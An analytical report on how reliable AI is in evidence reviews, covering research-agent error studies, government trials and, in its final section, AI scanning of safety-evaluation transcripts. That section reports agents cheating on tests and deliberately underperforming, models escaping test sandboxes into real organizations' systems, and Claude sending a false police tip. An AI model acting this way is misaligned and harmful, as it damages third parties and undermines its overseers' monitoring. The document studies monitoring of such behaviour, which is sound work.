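Results from similar systems are only indirect evidence. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 kept at least 90% of the relevant records in each of five reviews, which suggests that other systems can achieve high screening sensitivity. Qwen 2.5, however, kept between 77% and 89%. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) argues that it makes little sense to compare such systems'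 numbers directly because they cover different fields and record data differently.

CESAR, Cochrane's project for testing AI tools on its own review updates, could have tested otto-SR independently. Gartlehner's presentation *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* lists otto-SR among nine tools shortlisted from 48 submissions, but Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. This choice is weak evidence about otto-SR's accuracy, because Cochrane judged the proposals on information from the developers and hadn't yet tried the tools. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026, but none seem to be public yet.

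The CESAR project drops a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Otto-SR's screening sensitivity of 96.7% would pass. The human reviewers in Cao's test, with 81.7%, would probably fail the second condition. For extraction, the limits are 90% and 98%. If CESAR measured extraction the way Cao and colleagues did, otto-SR's 93.1% would meet the first limit but not the second, although it was 13 percentage points higher than the human reviewers' score.

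Early experience at Cochrane also casts doubt on how much time such tools save. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief reports that each review has taken longer with the tools tried so far than it would by hand, partly because both the tools and their users need long training. Some of that extra time should disappear once a team has learned a tool. The two-day figure for otto-SR comes from its developers, who already knew how to use it.

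## Early errors in the work of research agents

Otto-SR follows a fixed sequence of steps, so misreading one trial doesn't change which trials it reads next. A research agent plans its own searches, based partly on its earlier findings. If it wrongly concludes that hospitals have tested only one type of bed alarm, it may search for that type alone and never find trials of other types.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for errors throughout the work of six agents. Five are commercial (Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok), and the sixth is an open-source agent from Salesforce. The paper's test, DeepHalluBench, contains 100 queries.

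### Splitting a run into claims and actions

An agent works in loops. In each loop, it plans an action such as a search, receives pages from a search engine, and summarizes what it found. The final report counts as the last summary. The commercial agents show these steps only on a web page, so the team wrote programs to reconstruct the loops from that page.

A language model then splits the user's query into separate conditions, the plans into single actions, and the summaries into single claims. For example, "alarms reduced falls at one hospital and had no effect at another" contains two claims. In 20 runs that people checked by hand, the average run had about 155 actions and 286 claims.

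Zhan and colleagues distinguish four categories of error:

- **Grounding:** the cited pages don't support a claim. The claim is misattributed if another retrieved page supports it and fabricated if none does.
- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence but neglects it.
- **Intent:** the agent's actions misread the query or ignore one of its conditions.
- **Propagation:** a planned action builds on an earlier unsupported claim.

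A "fabricated" claim may still be true, since the test only checks whether the pages in the run support it.

To score neglected evidence, a program sorts the retrieved passages into groups with similar content and ranks the groups by relevance to the query. Each ignored group adds a penalty:

penalty = passages in the group × less relevant groups that the agent used ÷ rank of the group

Suppose there are five groups of three passages, and the agent ignores only the second most relevant group. The penalty is the ignored group's size (3) times the number of less relevant groups the agent used (3), divided by the ignored group's relevance rank (2), which gives 4.5. The score is this penalty divided by the worst case, which is ignoring only the most relevant group (3 × 4 ÷ 1, or 12). The score here is 0.38 even though the agent ignored only one of five equal groups, so it is not the share of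 evidence ignored. It also penalizes ignoring a small group less than ignoring a large one, so it is least sensitive to a missed minority finding.

### Error rates in six agents

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglect score | Query conditions ignored | Actions built on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 19% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4% | 0.6% |
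| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 11% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28% | 0.9% |

No agent did best on everything. Salesforce's agent neglected the least evidence, perhaps because it retrieved less, but it misattributed the most claims and ignored the most conditions.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the team chose queries that provoke errors. It ran two other agents on queries from three existing collections and kept the 25 from each collection that produced the most errors. It then added 25 unanswerable queries, each made by changing a detail in an answerable one.

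The labels are also imperfect. A small model labels the clear cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 labels the rest. This procedure was right on 95% of claims in a standard fact-checking test and 87% in a scientific one, so there could be nearly as many labelling errors as fabrications. DeepSeek-V3.2 tends to accept doubtful claims, which probably lowers the reported rates. In the hand-checked runs, people initially found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed, and in about 4% after the team revised the instructions twice. The 4% may be too low because the team based its revisions on the same 20 runs.

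There don't seem to be DeepHalluBench results for the leading agents of late 2026. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of finished reports, suggests that newer agents still leave out a lot. For coverage, Claude Opus 5 with web search scored 57 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48, while the older o3 Deep Research scored 49. The scores don't show at which step the agents lost the missing material.

### Whether errors cascade

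Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect" in which early errors lead to later ones, but only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on earlier unsupported claims. At Gemini's rate of 1.1%, fewer than two actions in a 155-action run would do so.

The evidence for the domino effect comes from a different measure. For Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, the team linked errors into chains and recorded where each chain began. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. This percentage leaves out sound actions and errors that didn't lead to other errors. If a run had two chains and both began in the first third, the figure would be 100%, even if nearly every action in the run was sound.

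The chains also include links between claims, which are not part of the share of actions. At an 11% fabrication rate, a run with 286 claims would have about 31 fabricated ones. The program links two of them if the first logically implies the second. So an agent that invents a number early and restates it in three later summaries creates a chain, even if the number never affects a search.

Early errors also have more opportunity to start chains, because more of the run comes after them. Suppose errors occur evenly throughout a run and the program links two at random. The earlier one falls in the first third unless both fall in the last two-thirds, so the probability is:

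1 − (2/3)² = 0.56

The team's figure of 57% is close to what chance would give. If the program could link only neighbouring errors, chance would give nearer to a third, and 57% would be more striking. But the result doesn't establish that early errors are especially harmful. Salesforce's agent showed a different pattern, with more than 40% of its errors in the last third.

A logical link between two errors also doesn't prove that one caused the other, since one misleading page could produce both. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attributing a failure to an earlier step requires rerunning the agent with that part of its history changed. Zhan and colleagues didn't do this, and it would be difficult with commercial agents.

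### Preference for early and repeated evidence

The agents used far fewer of the passages they retrieved late in a run than of those they retrieved early, even when the best late pages were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this an "anchor effect" and suggest that agents stop attending to new information once early findings fill their context. Some models also favour the first documents when summarizing a fixed set, but here the evidence is ordered by when the agent found it.

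Ignoring late pages may sometimes be sensible. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) finds that useful evidence "arrives early or not at all", while later searches mostly return redundant text. A late page can be highly relevant and still repeat what the agent has already found, and the relevance measure in DeepHalluBench doesn't separate new information from repetition. Salesforce's agent also favored early evidence only slightly. On 20 queries, the first third of the run accounted for 39% of the evidence use, compared with 33% if use had been even. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 hardly changed this.

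The agents' second preference was for findings that appear in more passages. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups in each run, agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. The gap was between 6 and 12 percentage points for every agent, and the small and large groups were almost equally relevant.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents prefer repeated evidence, but agents could use large groups of passages more often without any such preference. A group counts as used if the agent used even one of its passages, so a large group has more chances to count. If agents ignored each passage independently 84% of the time, they would ignore a group of two about 70% of the time (0.84²), which is already below the 74% observed for large groups.

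Either way, a minority finding is more likely to disappear. Suppose nine pages say that bed alarms reduced falls by 25%, and one equally relevant page describes the rehabilitation ward where falls increased. If the average rates apply and the agent uses the two groups independently, it will mention:

- only the reduction in 21% of reports
- only the increase in 12%
- both in 4%
- neither in 62%

So when a report mentions the reduction, it leaves out the increase about five times in six. The official sees up to nine citations for the reduction and none for the increase, and reasonably concludes that the sources agree. If all nine pages repeat one trial, as in the controlled tests of repeated reports, the citations aren't independent evidence either. Most of the loss occurs because the agents ignore so much evidence altogether, since even a finding in a large group would be left out 74% of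 the time.

### Which errors predict failure

A larger study from June 2026, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, relies more on human judgement. Wang, Feng and colleagues gave 465 questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each model in two agent programs, for a total of 2,790 runs. They divided each run into segments with a single purpose, such as finding candidates or checking a source. Two models proposed which segments contained errors, and human experts checked the proposals against the full run. An error had to involve a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses didn't count.

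Errors appeared in 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, but also in 36.9% of those that ended in a right one. In one successful run, the agent had to identify an essay whose author later gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A helper agent reported that it had confirmed all seven, but the record contained no searches that could have confirmed them. The main agent repeated the claim but still named the right essay, so a test of final answers would count the run as a complete success.

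The most common fault was a gap in the evidence for a claim, but several rarer faults were more strongly associated with a wrong answer:

- failing to check a condition
- searching among the wrong candidates
- sticking to an early candidate
- misreading what a condition meant

These faults combined in one agent's work on a question about a snooker match. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the conditions. One condition concerned the year the loser turned professional, but the agent checked the winner's year and accepted the match. It then spent several steps looking up the referee instead of considering other matches.

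An agent with a gap in its evidence may still give the correct answer, as with the essay, while a missed check removes a chance to reject a wrong one. That would explain the pattern, though the study shows only an association. The ranking is also based on questions with one short answer, but in a report for the official, an unsupported claim about injuries does harm even if the overall conclusion is right.

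Experts marked 2.9% of search segments as errors, compared with 60.5% of segments in which the agent chose an answer and 51.8% of segments in which it wrote the final answer. Part of this difference comes from the definition of an error, which excludes failed searches but includes unjustified commitments. The experts could also see the correct answer, which may have made errors in failed runs easier to notice.

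In failed runs, first errors clustered at the beginning and the end, so early errors are only part of the problem. Even with a program that tracks each claim and its support, the best model found the first error in only 24% of 1,000 test runs.

### False information that arrives late

An experiment that controls when false information enters a run gives a more direct test of timing. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote misleading documents for 100 research tasks, each supporting a conclusion that they had confirmed to be false. They tested two open agent programs with three models each and counted the final reports that endorsed the false conclusion:

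| When the false information entered | Reports that adopted it |
|---|---|
| Before research began | 40.5% |
| During research | 44.2% |
| Just before writing | 85.5% |

No report reached the false conclusion when there was no misleading document. Early false information was therefore harmful, but less so than late false information. Although an early error has more time to spread, later searches could probably turn up evidence that challenged or displaced it. Checking only the first steps would miss the later stage, when these agents were most easily misled.

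Adding more misleading documents made little difference in the open programs, which adopted the misleading content in 54.7% of reports with one such document and 58.3% with five. The rate for Gemini's commercial agent rose more, from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

### Correcting errors during a run

The damage an error does depends on whether the agent recovers from it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds recovery to the usual calculation of how errors compound across steps. In one illustration, an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing failure at each step. If the agent also has a 5% chance per step of correcting it, half of errors end in failure. If the chance of correction is 20%, only a fifth do.

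Measurements of how often agents catch their own errors vary widely. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents corrected 54.8% of 1,202 errors in computer tasks without help, typically within two steps. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents resumed their own failed runs without being told that anything was wrong, and one of them, Kimi-K3, recognized only 8% to 18% of the existing errors. Because the second test starts from failed runs, it leaves out errors that the agents had already fixed. Neither paper covers research, where a false claim may not produce a visible sign such as an error message or the wrong window.

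Search agents seem to carry on after a serious error. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined failed searches and found that agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive mistake. Only 22.8% of the failures were cases where the agent never found the decisive evidence. An earlier answer can also interfere with how a model reads evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier answer lowered one model's accuracy by 16.1 percentage points, even though the model was given passages containing the right answer.

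One remedy is to delay conclusions. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) adds a control program to an open research agent. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, the program gives it three scores from 0 to 1: how far it would narrow the remaining explanations, how much contrary evidence it would override, and how much later work would depend on it. The program averages the scores and multiplies the result by the chance that later research would fail to expose a mistake. If the product exceeds 0.35, the agent must wait. With an average of 0.6, for instance, the program accepts a conclusion if later research has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake (a product of 0.30) but blocks it if that chance is 20% (0.48). If strong contrary evidence appears after a conclusion is accepted, the program withdraws it and marks whatever depended on it as out of date.

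With GPT-4o, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence contradicted fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. Blocking alone reduced it to 14.5%, while withdrawing conclusions without blocking any left it at 31.2%. The measure favours blocking, because accepting a conclusion later leaves less time for new evidence to contradict it. The reports improved less, but they did so with all four models tested. For example, the share of expected findings included in GPT-5.4's reports rose from 36.5% to 40.3% on one set of tasks.

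Agents are poor at revising finished reports without help. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, had three models revise reports on 50 tasks. When the models had to find the faults themselves, their scores changed by −0.5 to +2.4 points out of 100. Feedback about gaps in the research raised scores by 8 to 15 points, but it was based on the scoring criteria, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

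A second round of feedback helped much less, and GPT-4.1's score fell by 5 points. In that round, its new report failed 24% of the criteria that the previous one had met. The agent rewrote the whole report each time, so correcting one passage could make others worse. Editing only the affected passages might avoid some of this loss, but the experiment didn't test this.

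## Government trials of AI-assisted evidence reviews

A research agent works alone, but many people who prepare evidence reviews use AI for some steps and edit the result themselves. Two trials for UK government departments tested this approach.

### Two researchers with one brief

In early 2024, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research consultancy, ran a comparison for the UK's culture and science departments. Two junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. According to Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, both had been at BIT for about two years and had written such reviews before. They received the same brief, search terms, selection criteria and templates. One worked without AI. The other used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, Claude 2 to screen and summarize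 them, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help draft the text. These were the hours they recorded:

| Phase | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing papers | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time overall. It was 36 hours ahead before revisions, but it then needed more revision than the other review, which used up about a quarter of that lead. Senior staff who read the drafts found the AI-assisted one repetitive and stilted, and one compared it to an undergraduate essay. It also tended to present each paper's findings in isolation, while the other draft explained how the findings related to each other. At least some of these readers knew which draft was which, and several said they were more suspicious of the AI-assisted one,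 which may have led them to ask for more changes.

The researcher using AI also noticed that Claude 2 worked well on one paper at a time but made surprising mistakes when drafting a section from summaries of several papers.

### Different sources, similar conclusions

The human review cited 20 papers and the AI-assisted review cited 22, but only four papers appeared in both. Even so, Egan and colleagues judged two of the three conclusions in each review to be similar, along with four of the six ways technology was said to affect growth.

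Two reviews can overlap this little simply because there are many suitable papers to choose from. If the researchers had picked their 20 and 22 papers at random from the same pool of N suitable ones, the expected overlap would be 20 × 22 ÷ N. An overlap of four implies a pool of 110 papers, so each review would contain about a fifth of them. This estimate is rough because famous papers are more likely to appear in both lists, which would make the true pool larger, and different search tools make overlap less likely, which would make it smaller. When the team typed the same question into Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no papers in common.

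The team matched the two reviews' conclusions by broad theme, so their similarity is weak evidence that the choice of papers didn't matter. Under "cost barriers", for example, the human review said that large firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review said that new technology can lower costs for small firms. These two statements might lead a government to different policies. The shared themes were also easy to reach. When the team gave ChatGPT 4 a single 350-word brief and asked it to go straight to conclusions, it also recommended better skills and support for adopting technology.

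### Why one pair is not enough

Researchers work at different speeds, and a trial with one person per method can't measure how much those speeds vary. If reviews without AI took 100 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 20 hours between researchers, the difference between two researchers would have a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28 hours. A gap of at least 27 hours, as in the BIT trial, would occur in about a third of pairs even if nobody used AI.

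The same problem affects the list of sources. Two people working without AI might also have had only four papers in common, but no second human review exists for comparison. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the project is effectively a case study. They suggest repeating it on many topics, or giving both researchers the same papers to isolate AI's effect on analysis and writing.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports the timing results of Ishikane's larger randomized trial of AI summaries. The estimated saving was also about 23%, or 7.9 minutes per task, but it was uncertain because the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower with AI to 17.3 minutes faster.

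### The Foreign Office pilot

The second government trial covered more reviews but mostly measured opinions. The Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy programme (K4DD) prepares quick evidence reviews for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten researchers used AI on 19 of the programme's products between October 2024 and April 2025. Most were reviews based on six days of work. The researchers used three tools, which the paper doesn't name: a general chat assistant, a research assistant that searches academic papers, and software for managing systematic reviews.

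The tools helped most at the start. Researchers used the chat assistant mainly to get to know a topic and clarify the question, and the research assistant to find and screen papers as well. They rated AI as "ideal" for four of the 19 products, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and of "no use" for three. Their written comments were more favourable about speed (44% positive and 6% negative) than about quality (22% positive and 28% negative), with the rest mixed.

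Complex questions with several parts caused the most trouble. The research assistant favoured often-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North, which is a serious bias for a programme about international development. The review software failed because the team couldn't fit it into an established routine for summarizing new research on mpox.

The K4DD pilot provides little evidence of how well AI can synthesize research. For legal reasons, researchers couldn't upload documents to the tools, and the programme also told them not to use AI to write the reviews. The BIT researcher did both, and BIT recorded its largest time savings in analysis and writing. The K4DD pilot also had no comparison group and didn't count errors. Both trials used tools that are now old, so their results are a poor guide to the speed or quality of current tools.

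### What a reader can detect in a finished review

A reader can find a false citation by looking it up. Avis and colleagues cite a test by Haman and Školník in which two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT claimed to have found did not exist. When Haman and Školník tested ChatGPT's Deep Research tool two years later, it was very effective at finding real and influential papers. This kind of error is therefore becoming rarer.

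A misreading takes longer to discover, because someone has to open the paper and find the relevant passage. During screening, Claude 2 told the BIT researcher that one study didn't cover the UK, but a footnote in the study showed that it did. If the researcher had rejected the paper on that basis, the finished review would have contained no trace of the mistake.

Readers can't discover that a source is missing by checking a review's references. Each BIT review has a credible list of about 20 references, and someone who read only one review would have no reason to suspect that it omitted 16 or 18 papers cited in the other.

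### How often people catch errors and omissions

No experiment seems to have tested whether readers notice missing studies in an AI-assisted evidence review. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors check AI-written messages and summaries.

In one experiment, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors didn't adequately correct them.

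Checking works better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be harder to spot than errors.

In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three doctors compared medical summaries with the source texts and highlighted sentences they thought were important and missing from the summaries. On average, they found 50.4% of the omissions, but individual results were 70%, 63% and 20%. Only about 15% of the sentences they highlighted were omissions according to the reference labels. GPT-5 made those labels, so some of the disagreement may reflect its judgement rather than the doctors' mistakes.

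For about half of the reviews, a program also flagged possible omissions. The doctors then found 60.3% of omissions themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. The doctors and the program together found 79.0%, but this figure counts a flagged omission as found even if the doctor ignored the flag. Editing reduced the omission rate in the summaries by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags.

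People also disagree about what a summary should include. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two doctors judged a program's ten strongest suggestions of missing content for each of 25 hospital summaries. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.8. Written inclusion criteria should reduce such disagreement in an evidence review, though the two BIT researchers chose mostly different papers using the same criteria.

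### Using a second model to look for omissions

Asking another model whether anything is missing works poorly. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, then tested whether models scored the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight ways of setting up the check scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

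Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the doctor-patient conversation and then looked for each one in the note. This method replaces an open question with a series of specific ones. The most sensitive version still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

People may be less prone to this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. In all these experiments, though, the checker had the full source. The official with 40 reports on bed alarms also has sources to check against, but someone who receives a review based on an open web search does not.

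### What checking costs

Checking extracted data can be much faster than extracting it by hand, because the reviewer knows which report and which fact to look for. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, AI extraction with human review took under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than human extraction. At those speeds, 40 studies would take about nine hours instead of 24.

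A small test suggests that AI assistance can save time without reducing accuracy. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trials with and without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, accuracy was 85% instead of 80%, and the average time per item fell from 114 to 83 seconds.

AI-drafted text can take longer to check. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. The BIT trial fits this pattern, since AI saved the most time on analysis but some of that time was lost in revision.

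Missing sources take the longest to find, because finding them means searching again. The BIT researcher without AI spent 33 hours finding and selecting papers. Repeating that work to check the AI-assisted review would have taken longer than the 27 hours that AI saved. A quicker check is to list some important studies before the review begins and see whether it includes them. This can reveal a poor search, but it can't find a study that nobody involved has heard of.

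### Current guidance

The main guidance is Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), written by more than 30 authors from organizations that produce or study evidence reviews. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the group produced a first version in September 2024 and a set of three papers in 2025, which it has since updated twice. The papers cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them.

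The latest version appears to date from April 2026. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* summarizes its advice for each stage. The company sells review software and describes the summary as its own interpretation:

| Stage | Advice on using AI |
|---|---|
| Search | Use it to explore a topic or to supplement a traditional search |
| Screening | Test it within the review before relying on it |
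| Extraction | Check the output and test the tool on the review's topic |
| Assessing bias | Use it only to supplement human judgement |
| Summarizing across studies | Not recommended |
| Combining numerical results | Language models are not acceptable, but they can write code that a qualified person checks |

Thomas and Hair give this reason for the stricter advice: "Summarisation is not synthesis". According to Nested Knowledge, a synthesis requires someone to consider whether the studies can validly be combined and to test how robust the result is. K4DD's ban on AI-written text would meet this standard, but BIT's use of Claude 2 to draft sections from several papers would no longer count as good practice.

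RAISE also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means people check the AI's outputs, as they should with drafted text or a translated search query. Validation means testing whether a tool performs well enough for a particular review, which can justify using its screening decisions without checking every one. After weighing the evidence and the likely harm from errors, reviewers decide whether to use the tool, use it with extra safeguards, or not use it.

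Cochrane and three other organizations that publish or support evidence reviews backed the aims of RAISE in November 2025. In *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), they allow AI if review authors can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. Authors remain responsible for the review. They must ensure human oversight and report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether to include a study, but generally don't need to report help with spelling or grammar.

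Cochrane's group for rapid reviews is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) tell authors not to fully automate any step. This would rule out running a system like otto-SR without human checks. They also warn that automation could produce large numbers of reviews that look sound but lack critical evaluation, and that editors would struggle to detect them.

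A general requirement for human oversight doesn't ensure that anyone will notice an omission. In the *CARE* experiment, attentive doctors with the source beside them missed half of the omissions. Gartlehner and colleagues offer more useful advice, which is to have a person do the work first and use AI as a second reviewer, for example to re-examine the abstracts that the person rejected.

Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone misses 13% of relevant studies. If an AI tool independently missed 10%, and the person reconsidered every abstract on which the two disagreed, together they would miss only 1.3%. Shared errors would raise that figure. Using AI this way adds work to screening, but it gives the reviewer specific studies to reconsider, which a reader of the finished review wouldn't have.

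## AI summaries of safety evaluations and incident logs

Organizations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour produce far more text than their staff can read. Most of it is transcripts, which record step by step what a model wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, analysed 6,390 of its transcripts in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Many are dozens of pages long. If they averaged 24 pages and a person needed a minute per page, reading them all would take about 2,550 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Testers therefore increasingly have models do the first reading.

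### Where models already read safety records

A scanner is a program that looks for a pattern in transcripts. The simplest scanners search for particular words. Others ask a language model a question about the transcript, such as whether the tested model refused the task. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* is a tool for building both kinds. It can process thousands of transcripts in parallel and compare a scanner's answers with human-labelled examples.

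This kind of reading works well for common behaviour. UK AISI found that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and that they said something like "the task can't be solved with the information provided" in about 30% of their messages. A table of scores would have shown only that these agents failed.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses models to look for cheating, such as an agent finding the answer to a test online. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three models read each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and doesn't count, and the intended solution. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10 for any cheating it finds and lists the messages where it occurs. CAISI averages the scores and reports cases with an average of at least 5.

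Averaging reduces false alarms, but it can remove a case that only one model noticed. If a model that finds nothing counts as zero, a case that one of the three models flags with full confidence averages 3.3, below the threshold. CAISI wanted to know how often agents cheat, and a few lost cases would hardly change that rate. Someone looking for a single dangerous act would be safer keeping everything that any of the models flagged.

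AI companies also use models to prepare documents for outside readers. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing its abilities and test results, and a risk report every three to six months. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting on their own. The appendices include the instructions for an automated auditor, which tests a model's behaviour, and for a judge model. They also include the judge's recap, so a document meant to support a decision about risk contains a model's summary of safety evidence.

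### What the published checks measure

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI, the testing organization METR and elsewhere, contains the most detailed public check. In its example, agents did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that agents had declined steps as too dangerous.

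A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many words. The team then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal, and a researcher labelled 400 samples for comparison. The language model had an F1 of 0.998 for separating refusals from other transcripts. It chose the right category 99.0% of the time, so it got about four of the 400 wrong.

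That is an excellent result, but it's unclear which model achieved it. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4. This matters because Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the check whenever the model changes. The team also refined one definition after reviewing the errors and checked the new version against the same samples, so the second check wasn't a fresh test.

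Refusals are also easier to recognize than most behaviour that safety testers worry about, and they were common enough here to affect the scores. Accuracy is much less informative for rare events. If five of 1,000 transcripts are serious, a scanner that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate.

METR started using models to monitor its tests before it had a way to check those monitors. METR's *MALT* (2025) provides one with a collection of human-reviewed transcripts in which agents exploit flaws in the scoring or deliberately underperform. METR prompted some of this behaviour, and some arose without prompting. The collection also includes runs confirmed to be harmless, without which a monitor that flagged everything would look perfect.

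CAISI had people check every case of successful cheating that it reported. This guards against false positives, but it can't reveal cheating that the reviewing models missed, and CAISI acknowledges that some may remain.

All of these checks concern single transcripts. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many serious cases a written summary of a large set of AI safety logs leaves out. The closest evidence is the work on clinical notes, where models detected added or altered facts much better than missing ones.

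### The incident that Anthropic's search missed

A 2026 search at Anthropic illustrates how this can go wrong. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar events.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs of hacking exercises in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the day after the search began, the company had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The two organizations that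 Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

No team of people could have read that many transcripts in a day, so the search was a success, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an agentic search, in which a model decides what to look for and where, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff had found the missed transcripts in August while collecting files for METR's planned independent investigation. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

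The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April. The missing transcripts changed the number of incidents and moved the start of the problem three months earlier. People discovered the omission because they had to assemble the same records again for a different purpose, not because they used a better model.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

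Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches half of all serious incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so 41% of the time. The four incidents were also similar, and the people who designed the search already knew about them. A serious incident that left no sign of internet access would never have reached Claude.

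In a less serious case that was also discovered late, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police had marked the tip as spam.

This doesn't mean the earlier searches failed. The July search covered hacking exercises, whereas Claude sent the tip while trying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The September search was for incidents as severe as the first four, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip and similar actions as significantly less severe. But someone who read in September that the company had searched 481 million transcripts could easily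 have concluded that nothing else had happened.

### When a log contains its own explanation

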